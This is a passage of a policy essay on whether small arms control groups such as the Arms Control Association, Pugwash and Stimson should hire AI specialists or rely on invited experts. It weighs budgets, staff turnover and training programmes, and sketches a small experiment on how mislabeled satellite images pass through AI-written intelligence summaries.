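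The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is closer to the Arms Control Association in size. In 2023 it had revenue of about $1.55 million and spent $1.18 million, according to 990finder, another website that republishes tax data. The main policy headings on the center's *Meet the Staff* page include nuclear weapons, missile defense, and biological and chemical weapons, but not AI. A summer intern wrote the center's July 2025 commentary on AI, which did not by itself give the center anyone to follow the subject after the summer.

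The Center had net assets of about $5.9 million at the end of 2023, nearly five times its spending that year. Some of that money may be restricted, but the figures suggest that a small group working on arms control might have reasons besides a lack of money for not hiring an AI specialist. It may reasonably prefer to concentrate on subjects it already knows. The Arms Control Association has made a serious commitment to AI compared with the Center, but the example of FAS shows that the Association could have done more to build its own staff.

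### The case for borrowing expertise

One view is that arms control organizations need only enough knowledge to ask good questions and choose the right specialists. A small group cannot employ experts in radar, software, psychology, nuclear operations and Chinese policy, but it can invite them for a day, compare their answers and explain to Congress where they disagree.

The association's work with Jack Shanahan supports this view. His article and speech were probably more useful than anything a newly hired engineer could have written about nuclear command. Pugwash's most practical idea, restricting silent software updates, also came from a meeting of invited specialists.

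Some of the best proposals, such as giving leaders more time to decide, also need little technical work. Supporters of the 2024 Biden-Xi statement did not have to prove how often a particular program failed.

Secrecy further weakens the case for hiring engineers. Without access to classified systems, an engineer might spend much of their time reading the same public documents as everyone else.

### What borrowed expertise cannot do

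The opposing view is that an organization without technical staff cannot tell when its advisers are wrong. Suppose an AI company tells a private roundtable that its model's confidence figures are reliable because answers marked "90 percent" were right nine times out of ten. A good generalist would ask how the company tested the model, and the company might reply that it used 5,000 past intelligence questions with known answers.

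The answers to the test may have been in the model's training data, in which case the test partly measured memory and could exaggerate how well the model would judge a new crisis. A well-informed policy analyst might know to ask about this, but to check the company's reply, someone would have to write new questions, run the model and analyze the results. An organization that depends entirely on guests would need one of them to have the time and independence to do that.

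Carnegie Corporation of New York sees a similar lack of technical fluency across the field, and it funded the Institute for Security and Technology's training program for that reason. Carnegie cites no survey in the grant record, but it has worked with many nuclear experts for decades, so its judgment deserves some weight.

There is also direct evidence that these organizations lose knowledge when individuals leave. Shannon Bugos, who wrote the association's report on its five technology workshops, is no longer on its staff list. Melanie Sisson, who summarized the 2019 workshop, and Nudhara Yusuf, the lead author of a chapter on AI governance, were not on Stimson's April 2026 list. Stimson's blockchain program ended the year Vestergaard left, and much of its work resumed only when she returned.

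One of the Arms Control Association's outside partners on the Firebreaks project changed early on. The Berkeley lab may suit the project better than the center it replaced, but the association had no technical staff of its own who could continue the work through the change.

Atomic researchers founded FAS, and Joseph Rotblat and Frank von Hippel were both physicists, so they could examine technical claims themselves instead of relying entirely on officials. Their closest equivalents today would be people who have built or tested advanced AI models, but the three organizations mostly meet such people as guests.

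Which view is right depends on what an organization wants to claim. Outside expertise is enough to argue for slower nuclear decisions or a pledge of human control, but much less adequate for claiming that a particular software safeguard works. Firebreaks is meant to recommend specific safeguards, so the association needs at least one person who can question the engineers between meetings and notice when two experts are using the same word for different tests. Outside specialists could still do most of the detailed work.

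### What a technical recruit could do

A recruit without a security clearance could still do useful experiments with public models. One could be a simple version of the chain of errors that Shanahan fears, using 200 public satellite photographs of vehicles:

1. Label the photographs, but deliberately describe 20 ordinary trucks as missile launchers.
2. Give the photographs and labels to a model that writes an intelligence summary.
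3. Give only the summary to another model that recommends a response.
4. Count how many of the 20 errors affect the recommendation.
5. Repeat the test with a warning that software wrote the labels.

If 15 errors got through without the warning and 14 with it, disclosure would have made little difference to these models. If only four got through with it, the association would have a reason to test the warning with people in a tabletop exercise. The result would not show how a classified system behaves, but it would give the association a small piece of evidence where it now has mainly expert opinion.

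The recruit could also improve the exercises. Many scenarios treat AI as simply right or wrong, but real software can fail in less obvious ways. It might give different answers to the same question, drop an important qualification when summarizing a report, or behave differently after an update. Someone who has worked with models could add realistic faults to the scenarios and check that players don't fail merely because the instructions are confusing.

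At Pugwash, the recruit might be most useful turning the Rome workshop's list into draft technical rules. The rules could specify, for example, how many days before an update a supplier must notify a warning center, which tests the supplier must repeat and how operators could return to the previous version. Engineers from different countries could then debate the draft at the next meeting. At Stimson, the recruit could work with Vestergaard's team to test whether inspectors can detect AI-generated video or forged certificates.

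The FAS manager's post suits someone who already has experience in policy or a related field and can read technical research. A recent graduate could enter this field through the Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which places people with peace and security organizations in Washington. The fellowship received $320,000 in January 2026, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). A fellow with a computer science degree could run small experiments while learning how arms control policy works.

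The Institute for Security and Technology's training program, the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, teaches nuclear specialists about AI. It combines intensive courses in Silicon Valley with research projects under AI and nuclear mentors. The program could help someone like Liang ask better technical questions without changing careers. An AI engineer might contribute as a mentor and learn about nuclear operations from the participants.

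A full-time recruit on the FAS salary would cost about $97,500 to $117,000 a year if benefits added 30 percent. That is 6 to 7 percent of the association's yearly spending but less than 1 percent of Stimson's. An equal share of the Firebreaks grant would not quite cover it. An experienced engineer could earn much more at an AI company, so the organizations would probably attract people who care strongly about the subject or want to move into policy.

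A one-year appointment might be too short, because an engineer could need months to learn how nuclear command works and whom to trust on it. Two years would cost between $195,000 and $234,000, less than half the Firebreaks grant. The association and Pugwash could share the post, since both need help turning broad safeguards into precise ones and each may have too little technical work for a full-time job.
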